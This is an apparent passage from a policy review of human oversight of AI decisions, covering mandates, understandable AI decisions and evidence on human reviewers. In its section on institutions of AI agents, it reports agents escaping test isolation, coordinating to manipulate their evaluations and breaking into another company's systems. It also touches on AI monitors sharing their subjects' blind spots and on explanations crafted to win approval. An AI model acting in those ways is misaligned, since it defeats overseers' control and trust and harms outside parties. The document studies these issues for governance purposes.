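The difficulty also makes the theory hard to test. Under the theory, disempowerment could look like prosperity, so good results don't count against it. A fairer test would compare governments that automate at different speeds to see whether policy still changes when voters change their minds. If policy changed as readily in the most automated states as in the others, that would be evidence against the theory.

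### Mandates as stopgaps

Even if governments agreed on which posts to reserve for people, the rules might not last. Kulveit and colleagues concede that limits on AI influence, including requirements for human oversight, would probably serve "mostly as stopgaps". Such limits usually require people to give up something valuable, and the more they give up, the more reason they have to evade the limits. A company might keep a human manager to satisfy the law while its AI made the decisions. A country that kept its limits could fall behind one that dropped them, so the limits would need international agreement.

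This pressure probably varies between institutions. Armies compete directly, and a slower army may lose a war. Courts and parliaments don't compete in that way, so a country could keep human judges for a long time and tolerate the disadvantages. The rules are therefore likely to fail first in the army, where they matter most according to the argument about power.

Temporary limits can still be worth having, because citizens can give up the power to refuse later but may be unable to regain it once they lose it. Kulveit and his co-authors see such limits as a step towards more lasting measures, including faster and more representative democratic processes and a requirement that people can understand what AI systems produce.

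### Seven principles for institutions of AI agents

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, looks at institutions whose members are themselves AI agents. The paper opens with an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, which were meant to work in isolation, found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised attempts to manipulate their evaluations. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Törnberg concludes that developers can't ensure good collective behaviour by aligning each model separately, and proposes seven principles for the rules that agents work under. He illustrates them with science done by AI:

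1. Agents that benefit from shared work must contribute to it, for example by reviewing papers before they may submit their own.
2. Agents with authority, such as editors, must record their decisions and face independent appeals.
3. Institutions should separate tasks that need different standards, such as judging whether a finding is sound and whether it is important.
4. Reviewers should come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models.
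5. Results should stay open to criticism and correction after publication.
6. People should set the goals and the acceptable risks, and let agents choose how to pursue them.
7. People should watch how agents respond to the rules, and revise the rules when they work badly.

The fourth principle is relevant to the Financial Stability Board's proposal to have AI monitor other AI. If a bank's agent and its monitor run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

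Törnberg shares Green's demand for evidence but would gather it differently. He proposes running matched groups of agents under different rules and comparing the results, which researchers can rarely do with human institutions. A journal can do this while it operates. A benefits office would be experimenting with families' rent money, so it would do better to test the rules on simulated claims first and then seek approval, as Green's procedure requires.

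The principles remain largely untested. Törnberg's example is MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that he designed and runs. It applies five of the seven principles, and he reports no results from it yet. He also points out that experiments can show whether agents stick to their goals, but not whether the goals are legitimate.

Törnberg differs most from Kulveit's group on his sixth principle, which gives people authority over aims and leaves the work to agents. That is enough for someone worried mainly about safeguards, but a government that sets the aims and has agents to carry them out no longer needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials or taxpayers. Törnberg insists that the people in charge must be accountable to those they affect, but none of his seven principles gives a government a reason to stay accountable once it can manage without its citizens.

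## The case for requiring understandability where people cannot take part

For decisions that people can't take part in, Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable, so that people can still navigate law, institutions and science on their own. They make this suggestion in a single sentence of their paper and don't specify who must understand what.

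One worry about AI-made law is that citizens couldn't follow it without AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes three ways such law could go wrong. AI could make new rules faster than people can learn them. AI judges could reason in a language that people can't decipher. AI could write rules that nobody can obey, such as a duty to guard against an unfathomable number of risks. Understandability would help with the first two problems but not the third, because people can understand a duty and still be unable to fulfil it.

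The concern about science has already arisen in mathematics. After OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, the Association for Human Mathematics called for a "return to a vision of science that centers human understanding" (Zhu, Lu and Ding, *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, 2026). A computer can confirm that a proof is correct without any mathematician knowing why the theorem is true.

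### What understanding can replace

A caseworker who must approve each refusal might notice a mistake before it does harm. If the office has too many claims for a caseworker to do this, understandable decisions let other people find some of the mistakes. A claimant has more reason than anyone to check her own refusal, and more time to do it than a caseworker with four minutes for each file. Understandable rules also let people plan ahead and object to the rules themselves.

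But understanding a decision doesn't give people power over it, and Zhu and colleagues hold that understanding alone can't make a decision legitimate or settle who has authority. Requiring understandability therefore can't replace appeals or public control of the rules.

### What must be understood, and by whom

Someone who asks to understand an AI decision might want to know about the rule, the single decision, the system's general behaviour or its effect on the institution. In the benefits office, different people need answers to different questions:

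| What they need to understand | Who needs it most | A question they should be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Claimants and the public | How much can I earn before I lose the benefit? |
| The single decision | The claimant, and the official who hears her appeal | Which fact led to the refusal, and would correcting it change the result? |
| The system's general behaviour | Expert auditors, and caseworkers who rely on it | Which kinds of claims does it get wrong? |
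| Its effect on the institution | Parliament and the public | Has the office begun refusing people it used to help? |

An office can do well on one of these and badly on another. Every refused claimant might receive a clear letter while nobody notices that refusals of self-employed people have doubled. An auditor might know the system's error rate without being able to explain any particular refusal.

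Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that officials don't need to understand an AI system's inner workings. If the system marks where two documents disagree, an official can check its work by reading both. Schmitz and Bryson think such checks will always be possible in a bureaucracy, as long as people can read the laws that go in and the decisions that come out. Kulveit and his co-authors fear that people may eventually be unable to read them, which is a good reason to require readability now.

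A full record of what a system did is not enough if people cannot understand it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes auditability, meaning that someone can reconstruct an AI agent's actions, from legibility, meaning that people can understand them. A log of ten thousand steps could be auditable but not legible. The document says that outsiders affected by an agent should also be able to understand its actions.

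The public needs something simpler and more stable. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people must be able to recognise, anticipate and navigate how institutions govern them. It recommends one public register in a consistent format, with a log of changes and advance notice of important ones. A claimant could then learn in March that the office will start counting overtime differently in May.

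### Three strengths of requirement

The strictest version of this requirement is that a model be simple enough for people to read. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built such a model to help place kidneys from deceased donors. In the United States, coordinators offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates while they look for someone to accept it. Nearly 30 per cent of recovered kidneys never reach a patient. Coordinators can skip down the list to save a kidney, but this is unfair to the patients they pass over.

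The system uses 113 readable rules, based on measurements such as the donor's kidney function, to recommend when to skip patients. It estimates the chance, *p*, that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. The researchers treated leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order as twice as bad as skipping patients unnecessarily, so the expected loss is 1 − *p* for keeping the order and 0.5*p* for skipping. Keeping the order is better when *p* is above two-thirds.

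A rule counts only if the whole range of its estimate falls on one side of two-thirds. For one group of kidneys the range was 49 to 71 per cent, so the system made no recommendation. It also makes no recommendation when its rules conflict. The rules still settled 93.5 per cent of cases. The benefits office could similarly use a list of about a hundred rules. One might recommend payment when the rent matches the tenancy agreement and payroll records confirm the claimant's income.

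A weaker rule would allow a complex model but require an explanation afterwards. The tool LIME, for example, fits a simple model that imitates the complex one on similar cases. The office could use it to tell a claimant that the gap in her address history counted most against her. Such an explanation is an approximation and may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues propose testing how often the simple model disagrees with the complex one and disclosing where it is unreliable. They prefer using a readable model from the start if it can do the job.

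A third approach is to require evidence that a person can check, however the system reached its result. In one case, a person living alone in San Diego County, California, lost food assistance because their income was too high. They had earned $728.11 and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits. The total was $2,678.41, and the limit was $2,082. Anyone with the figures and the rule can check this without knowing anything about the software. The benefits office could attach the payslips, the calculation and the rule to every refusal based on income.

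Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, used 50 such cases to test a program that checks whether an agency's explanation fits the law. A language model translates the regulations and the explanation into logical statements, and separate software checks them for contradictions. They created contradictions by reversing each case's outcome, so that "income too high" became a reason for approval. The program correctly classified about 98 per cent of the original and reversed cases, but was less reliable at identifying which regulation the explanation contradicted.

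Real mistakes are usually subtler than a reversed outcome, so the test can't show how many faulty letters the program would catch. The test also doesn't check whether the facts are correct, so a letter that refused someone because of another person's criminal record could pass.

Checkable evidence is probably the most useful of the three for a claimant, because she doesn't have to trust the system or its explanations. But it suits decisions that apply a rule to facts. A payslip can't prove that someone will commit fraud, so for predictions the office would need a readable model, or at least good evidence of how often the system is right.

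### What people gain from understanding

To challenge a refusal, people need to know its grounds, and Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla add that these must be legal grounds. A list of the factors that most influenced a model is little help to a claimant if the refusal letter doesn't include the rule she failed to meet.

Understanding also makes it easier to correct many decisions at once. In the kidney study, experts could review 113 rules instead of 21,574 kidneys. As a trial, an AI agent compared the rules with medical research. It suggested keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight, though clinicians still need to review these suggestions. Six of the eight concerned kidneys with acute injuries. The rules were to skip down the list because such kidneys had been hard to place, but recent studies suggest that they don't necessarily do worse after a transplant.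 A complex model could learn the same pattern from the same records, and experts would find it much harder to spot.

Consent also depends on understanding, because citizens can't sensibly accept or oppose a rule they don't know about. Zhu and colleagues imagine a community choosing between energy projects using reliable AI forecasts. People at first want the most electricity, but may change their minds once they see how much land it would take. Their understanding of what they value changes even though the forecasts stay the same.

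Kulveit and his co-authors care most that people don't have to depend on AI interpreters. If only an AI system can tell people what the law requires, whoever controls it can mislead them about their rights. Most people already rely on lawyers for this, and an AI that explains the law in plain words could help those who can't afford one. But someone who doubts a lawyer's advice can ask another lawyer, who can read the same statute. The requirement can be met if enough independent people can still check what the interpreters tell everyone else, even if not every citizen is a legal expert.

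### The price in accuracy

The most serious objection is that a readable model may make more mistakes, and so hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Pollack and colleagues compared their rules with a complex, hard-to-read model, which was correct for 81.5 per cent of the kidneys. The rules left 6.5 per cent of the kidneys for experts to decide. With the complex model filling in for the experts, the rules were correct for 80.2 per cent. When mistakes were weighted by severity, the rules' total error was 9.1 per cent higher. In a benefits office with 100,000 claims a year, a gap of 1.3 percentage points would mean 1,300 more wrong decisions.

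Most of the accuracy lost by using readable rules instead of the complex model was lost on a small group of difficult cases. The researchers drew their rules from two separate models. For 79 per cent of kidneys, both sets of rules gave the same confident answer, and they were right 84.9 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for the complex model. About two-thirds of the lost accuracy came from the 14 per cent of kidneys for which only one set gave a confident answer. An office could therefore use readable rules for the clear cases and send more of the difficult ones to people.

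Other research suggests that what an institution gives up by requiring readable models depends on the task. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks, in which readable models were less accurate than opaque ones, but only by a limited amount. It also cites a study of public policy settings that found no direct trade-off between readability and accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets and found that those designed to be as simple as possible took much longer to train, though this matters little to an office that trains a model once and uses it all year.

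*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that what matters is how well the person and the system perform together. A caseworker may learn where an opaque system goes wrong, but an update can then change its weaknesses without her knowing. With a readable model she can see what changed, so the office may make better decisions even if the model is slightly less accurate. This argument doesn't apply when the system decides alone.

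Language models can lose more accuracy when they are trained to be understandable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only to get mathematics problems right made its solutions hard for people to evaluate in limited time. They instead trained it to convince a weaker model that checked its work, while also training it to produce wrong solutions that might fool the checker. The checker became harder to fool, and the correct solutions became easier for people to check. But the model trained this way solved only 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for one trained only to be correct, a difference the researchers called a legibility tax.

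Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, nearly eliminated the tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. Accuracy was 57.0 per cent before rewriting and 56.9 per cent after, while their version of the older method reached only 22.3 per cent. They used small models from 2023 and 2024 and didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check. The rewritten solution must reach the same answer but need not follow the same reasoning, so a claimant could use it to check a result, but an auditor couldn't rely on it to learn how the system works.

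An institution that needs a complex model could still make the model's general behaviour understandable to experts. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that American attempts to make government more comprehensible are making it less capable. He would have each agency keep a dossier on its model's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and go through a new legal process when an update materially changes the model. Courts would defer more to agencies that had evaluated their tools in a way others could audit. These measures would help judges and auditors more than claimants, who would still need reasons when their own claims were refused.

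A requirement that lowers accuracy by one percentage point is also much more likely to last than one that lowers it by twenty, because people tend to evade burdensome rules.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies may refuse to reveal how their systems work. Schmitz and Bryson reply that transparency is a design choice, and that an agency can demand it when buying a system. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) similarly says contracts should specify when a person must authorise a decision and what competence and workload the system assumes. The benefits office has the most bargaining power before it signs. When it refuses a claim, it can also show the claimant the payslips and legal rule behind the decision without publishing any of the vendor's code.

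People could also exploit what they learn. If claimants know that the office investigates only rents above a certain amount, dishonest ones will claim rents just below it. But this doesn't justify hiding the rules of entitlement, because people are supposed to know those rules and act on them, as when someone sends two payslips because the law requires two. The office could publish all the rules of entitlement and show its methods for detecting fraud only to auditors and courts.

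### Explanations written to win approval

AI systems can also exploit the requirement by producing explanations that satisfy people without informing them. Institutions can do the same, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* warns that documents become mere show when they no longer match what an institution does. Even an accurate explanation can mislead people. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) presents a method that shows how much each fact contributed to a prediction, but cautions that this information may give people unwarranted confidence or lead them to mistake a statistical pattern for a cause.

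In *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (October 2026), the computer scientist Jérémie Lumbroso proposes a way to tell informative explanations from those that only win approval. He argues that every consequential choice an AI agent makes should come with the condition that would have reversed it, stated so that someone else can test it. He recommends recording five things: the options, the recommendation, the reasons, the degree of confidence, and what would change the recommendation.

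Suppose the benefits system refuses a claim because the claimant's income is over the limit. According to its record, the system counted a March bonus as regular pay and would recommend paying the claim if the bonus were a one-off. The claimant now knows what to dispute, and an official can check whether treating the bonus as a one-off would actually change the recommendation.

In Lumbroso's test, someone who took no part in the decision reads only the record and predicts what the system would do if a particular fact changed. The tester then runs the same system on the original case and the changed one, without showing it the record. If the bonus becomes a single payment and the system still refuses the claim, the condition stated in the record may be false. The tester should also change something irrelevant, such as the claimant's surname. If that reverses the decision, the system may be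 relying on something the record doesn't mention. Either result calls for investigation, because the system might simply be unstable.

The test makes it harder to pass off a vague or invented explanation, but Lumbroso has not yet run it on any case. His experience suggests that people and AI systems would need practice to write useful conditions. When he checked ten from his projects' records, all ten described the consequences of being wrong instead of what would change the decision. In the benefits office, this would be like writing that a mistaken refusal would cost the office three months of back payments. A system could also pass the test while acting unlawfully. If it refused everyone from one district and recorded that it did so, the predictions would be correct.

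Lumbroso would ask people for testable reasons too. In Virginia, judges could follow or ignore a recommendation to keep low-risk offenders out of prison without having to explain why. A study he cites found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than white defendants with the same risk score. Nobody could learn from the records why a judge had chosen a particular sentence. He claims that written reasons would have given others something to examine, but not that they would have narrowed the gap.

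### Designing systems for human understanding

In a November 2026 proposal, Zhu and colleagues give four reasons why people should understand a system that already makes and checks its decisions better than they could. Understanding helps people decide what they want, act effectively, and govern together, and it is worth having for its own sake. Only the second reason, acting effectively, depends mainly on finding or fixing faults, so the case for understanding would still hold if machines stopped needing human correction.

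They want designers to set requirements for understanding before building a system, as they do for speed or safety. Each requirement should specify who must understand what, why, and how deeply. It should also specify what help they may use, how much effort it may take, and who can revise the requirement. The benefits office might require that a claimant can work out, using only her letter and the public register, whether a new part-time job would end her payments.

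That example also includes a test of understanding. Zhu and colleagues warn that a person who finds an explanation clear, or can repeat it, may not have understood it. They would ask people to apply what they know to an unfamiliar case. Such testing can become a way of monitoring people, and explanations tailored to each person can become persuasion. The office could test its letters on volunteers instead of examining claimants.

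Several of their designs avoid slowing the system down. The office could send its decisions on time while caseworkers study completed claims. It could write different accounts for claimants, auditors and parliament, all based on the same body of evidence. If new evidence changed one account, a named person would check the others, so that the public version didn't leave out a doubt in the technical one.

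Zhu and colleagues tried their approach only on two imagined cases, which they judged themselves, and they accept that existing tools and working practices may often be enough. Their proposal is most useful for making an institution specify who needs to understand its decisions and pay for that understanding. The benefits office would have to budget for testing its letters, keeping its register up to date and giving caseworkers time to study finished claims, even in years when this work didn't make its decisions more accurate.

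## Do human reviewers correct the machine's errors?

The positions rest on different values, but they also depend on whether human reviewers correct a machine's errors, whether they can keep doing so as decisions become faster and more numerous, whether people can understand what AI systems decide, and whether democratic processes can cope with the decisions left to them. Someone who wants a human judge out of respect for the defendant may not care much whether that judge does better than a machine. But lawmakers often require human review to catch mistakes, though Green found that they rarely cite evidence that it works.

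### How review can add errors

As Huq points out, reviewers also reverse some correct decisions. A good system makes far more right decisions than wrong ones, so even a low rate of mistaken reversals can cancel the benefit of review.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefits system decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 4 per cent of them wrong. Caseworkers review every claim, catch 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly reverse 2 per cent of the correct decisions. They fix 1,600 of the 4,000 errors but create 1,920 new ones among the 96,000 correct decisions. That leaves 4,320 errors, 320 more than there would have been without the review.

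The same caseworkers could do more good by reviewing fewer claims. Suppose they review only the 10,000 claims the system is least certain about, and these contain 2,000 of its errors. At the same rates, they fix 800 errors and create 160, which leaves 3,360 errors across all claims.

| | No review | Review of all 100,000 claims | Review of the 10,000 least certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the system makes | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
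| Errors caseworkers fix | 0 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Errors caseworkers create | 0 | 1,920 | 160 |
| Errors that remain | 4,000 | 4,320 | 3,360 |

Let *e* be the share of reviewed decisions that the system got wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of correct decisions that they reverse. Review reduces the number of errors when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*, or equivalently when *e* is greater than *w* / (*c* + *w*).

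For these caseworkers the threshold is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 4.8 per cent. The system's overall error rate of 4 per cent is below it, but the 20 per cent error rate among the least certain claims is above it. The condition gets harder to meet as machines improve. If the system made errors in only 1 per cent of claims, caseworkers who caught 40 per cent of them would add more errors than they removed if they wrongly reversed more than about one in 250 correct decisions.

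This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they aren't. Suppose the office makes 20,000 refusals, 800 of them wrong, and caseworkers review only those 20,000. At the same rates, they would save 320 families from a wrongful refusal but wrongly pay 384 other claims. That adds 64 errors overall, but the review still does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

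### People and AI in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI performed alone, and the two performed together. To compare experiments with different scoring systems, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

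On average, people working with AI did considerably better than people working without it (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An institution that cared only about performance would therefore have done better, on average, to use the stronger of the two alone.

The averages cover tasks with very different results. When people were better than the AI, people and AI together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the combination scored 69 per cent, below the AI. On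 the birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and the combination scored 90 per cent. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

AI systems have improved enormously since 2023, so those experiments tested machines that are now out of date. If the pattern still holds, the improvement weakens the case for human review, because AI now outperforms people at more tasks. Some later results fit the pattern. In an experiment on detecting lies, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model that was 90 per cent accurate were only 76 per cent accurate themselves. They could have come close to the model's accuracy by agreeing with it every time.

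*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with access scored 76 per cent and those without scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92. The doctors were consulting the model, not checking its finished decisions, but they evidently gained little from a model that outperformed them.

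The design of the experiments may understate how well people can work with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the pooled results. A typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told them which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions with such feedback. People and AI together scored somewhat higher than the better of the two alone when there was feedback (*g* = 0.12) and somewhat lower when there was none (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

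Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative because no study had randomly given feedback to some people and not others. It is still a plausible reason for hope, but it also reveals a weakness in the benefits office, where a caseworker who signs a wrongful refusal may never hear of it unless the family appeals, and then perhaps months later, when she can't remember the file.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or has little data. Courts provide some of the best evidence from real work, because judges have used risk scores for years and there are records of what defendants did next.

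### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail judges in the United States decide whether defendants can go home before trial. Many see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence, and they are free to ignore it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied how well judges in a large mid-Atlantic city used that freedom.

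Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers relied on the court's more or less random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released many more people than others, so the behaviour of the extra people they released helped to show what the stricter judges' detainees would have done. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look less accurate merely for being lenient.

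When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have done. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than random overrides would have. Overall, the overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. But the remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

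An agency would struggle to pick the better reviewers from their CVs. The better judges had similar experience and politics to the others, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The agency would have to measure reviewers' overrides instead, which is possible only where there is an outcome to measure. Angelova and colleagues could score bail decisions because a bail decision is legally a prediction about misconduct, but nobody can score a decision to forgive a claimant's debt in the same way.

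*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In cases chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score based on age and criminal history. The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often in those cases than in the others, but made wrong decisions at the same rate in both.

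Decisions based on the score alone would have been harsher than the judge's, requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Whether the judge did better than the score depends on how bad unnecessary cash bail is compared with failing to require it from someone who goes on to offend. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly preferable if the first mistake is at least 1.78 times as bad as the second. At lower ratios, the data don't show which is better. The results are interim, based on about 40 per cent of the trial's cases.

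The Wisconsin score did badly mainly because it used its own cut-off, which was strict. In the mid-Atlantic study, the algorithm had to release as many people as each judge did, so only its ranking of defendants mattered. A system can therefore rank cases by risk better than people do and still make worse decisions if someone sets the cut-off in the wrong place. The benefits office could have the same problem with a system that ranks claims well but requires too much proof before paying.

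Georgia's parole officers seem at first to have done better than the bail judges. A risk score recommends how closely an officer should supervise each person released from prison, and the officer can choose a stricter or looser level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied 8,352 people whose scores were near the boundary between levels. Among those whose officers followed the score, 62 per cent were arrested again within three years, compared with 55 per cent of those whose officers chose stricter supervision. Choosing looser supervision made no significant difference.

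But the officers may not have been better than the machine at spotting who was dangerous. Closer supervision might reduce reoffending for anyone who gets it, so the officers could have had the same success with people chosen at random. The overrides that loosened supervision are more interesting for an agency short of money, because they saved staff time without a measurable increase in arrests.

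### Agreeing because it is safer

People may follow a recommendation because it protects them, even if they learn nothing from it. Before June 2011, Kentucky's bail judges could already see a prediction of each defendant's risk. That month, a new policy added a recommendation not to demand money bail from people at low or moderate risk, but the risk calculation stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the risk prediction.

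Lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about half. Part of the increase may have come from judges who hadn't looked at the risk scores before and now had to. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. It also had a clear effect on decisions about people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low scores would hardly have surprised judges.

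Albright argues that if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed a recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it. The evidence fits this explanation without proving it, since nobody observed the judges' motives. Elish's operators took the blame for a machine's failure, while Albright's judges may have used a machine to avoid blame, so an official's incentives probably depend on whom the institution tends to punish.

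The benefits office could easily give a caseworker a reason to sign refusals she doubts. If she overrides a refusal and pays a fraudster, she has to explain herself, but if she signs a wrongful refusal, she can blame the system. The office therefore shouldn't count her agreement as independent confirmation that the system was right. It might show her the evidence and the system's risk estimate without recommending a decision, though Albright's study doesn't establish whether judges decided more accurately without a recommendation.

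### Errors that look right

Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew what was wrong with each one.

The workers caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77 per cent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions. Not understanding the rules also made them reject correct answers. Only 21 per cent of workers accepted one correct suggestion that looked wrong to anybody who didn't know a technical distinction.

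A benefits caseworker with four minutes to review a case might well notice that the system has read a £1,200 payslip as £12,000. She is less likely to notice that it has applied last year's overtime rule, because the resulting figure looks ordinary.

When workers had to type in the right value after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. They also reversed fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. An office that requires a written reason for every override but only a click to agree may discourage overrides in the same way. A bonus for the most accurate workers had no consistent effect, although Beck and colleagues point out that the bonus was small and the task may have been too hard.

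Reviewers' attitudes to AI mattered more. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate than enthusiasts, because they missed fewer errors. This is a correlation, so training people to distrust AI might not make them more accurate. Such training would also be a poor policy if it led them to reverse correct decisions more often.

Some medical evidence also suggests automation bias. In studies that Sánchez reviews, people reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and bad advice from a model misled even doctors trained in AI. Sánchez treats these findings as tentative because each comes from a single study or a limited study design.

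People also miss errors for reasons other than automation bias. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces without telling them what any algorithm had decided. Most pairs showed two different people whom one of four commercial face recognition systems had wrongly matched. Operators can make such a system stricter to reduce false matches, but the remaining ones are of people who look very much alike.

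The volunteers accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches from the loosest settings and 21 per cent of those from the strictest. They also failed to accept a third of the true matches, although the researchers had chosen difficult ones and counted "not sure" as a rejection. If reviewers performed like this at the strictest settings, they would reduce total errors only when at least about 30 per cent of the matches they saw were false. A police force might still want the review, since arresting the wrong person is usually worse than missing a match.

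The result suggests that a reviewer's catch rate depends partly on the system. As a system improves, it makes fewer easy errors and leaves people with the hard ones, so *e* and *c* can fall together. Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers' rate of accepting false matches varied nearly twofold even between systems of comparable accuracy. An agency that intends to rely on reviewers should test them on each product before buying it.

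Discrimination is particularly hard to catch one case at a time. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment on hiring and lending with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI's advice as a fair one's. According to the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), using the fair system reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it.

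The participants make such decisions for a living, so the finding is harder to dismiss than one about online volunteers. It is also plausible, because a loan officer who sees one rejected woman can't tell whether the system would have accepted a similar man. Finding discrimination is therefore a job for the audit team, which can compare thousands of results.

### Sending reviewers the right cases

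The most encouraging large trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed the most human attention. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to that arrangement or to one in which AI first scored each scan from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. These radiologists also had support from the AI as they read.

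Sánchez reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent less reading. A higher detection rate could still hide a problem if more cancers then appeared between screenings. In the final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI, so AI-supported screening was no worse by the trial's standard. It found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without AI, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

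That is a better catch rate with no rise in false alarms and much less human work. But both groups in the trial relied on radiologists. No group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected. It also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how often screening led to unnecessary treatment.

The MASAI arrangement resembles the benefits office's review of its 10,000 least certain claims. But the Swedish programme kept one reader for the low scores, whereas the office would leave 90,000 claims, including 2,000 with errors, to the system. A mistake like Catherine Taylor's false record might be among them, because treating a false record as true would not lower the system's confidence.

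Scores can also fail in other ways. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography AI, the older of which MASAI had used. The two versions gave the top score to 87.1 and 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, but to only about 45 per cent of the cancers that appeared between screenings. More than half of these later cancers, which radiologists had originally missed, would therefore have received the lighter check.

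With language models, it may be unclear what the score measures. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a small study of AI for public services, used scores extracted from a model to decide which outputs should go to a reviewer, but cautions that nobody had validated them as measures of confidence in the final answer. Even competent reviewers will correct few errors if the wrong cases reach them. The benefits office should check whether its "uncertain" claims contain more errors than the rest before it stops reviewing the rest.

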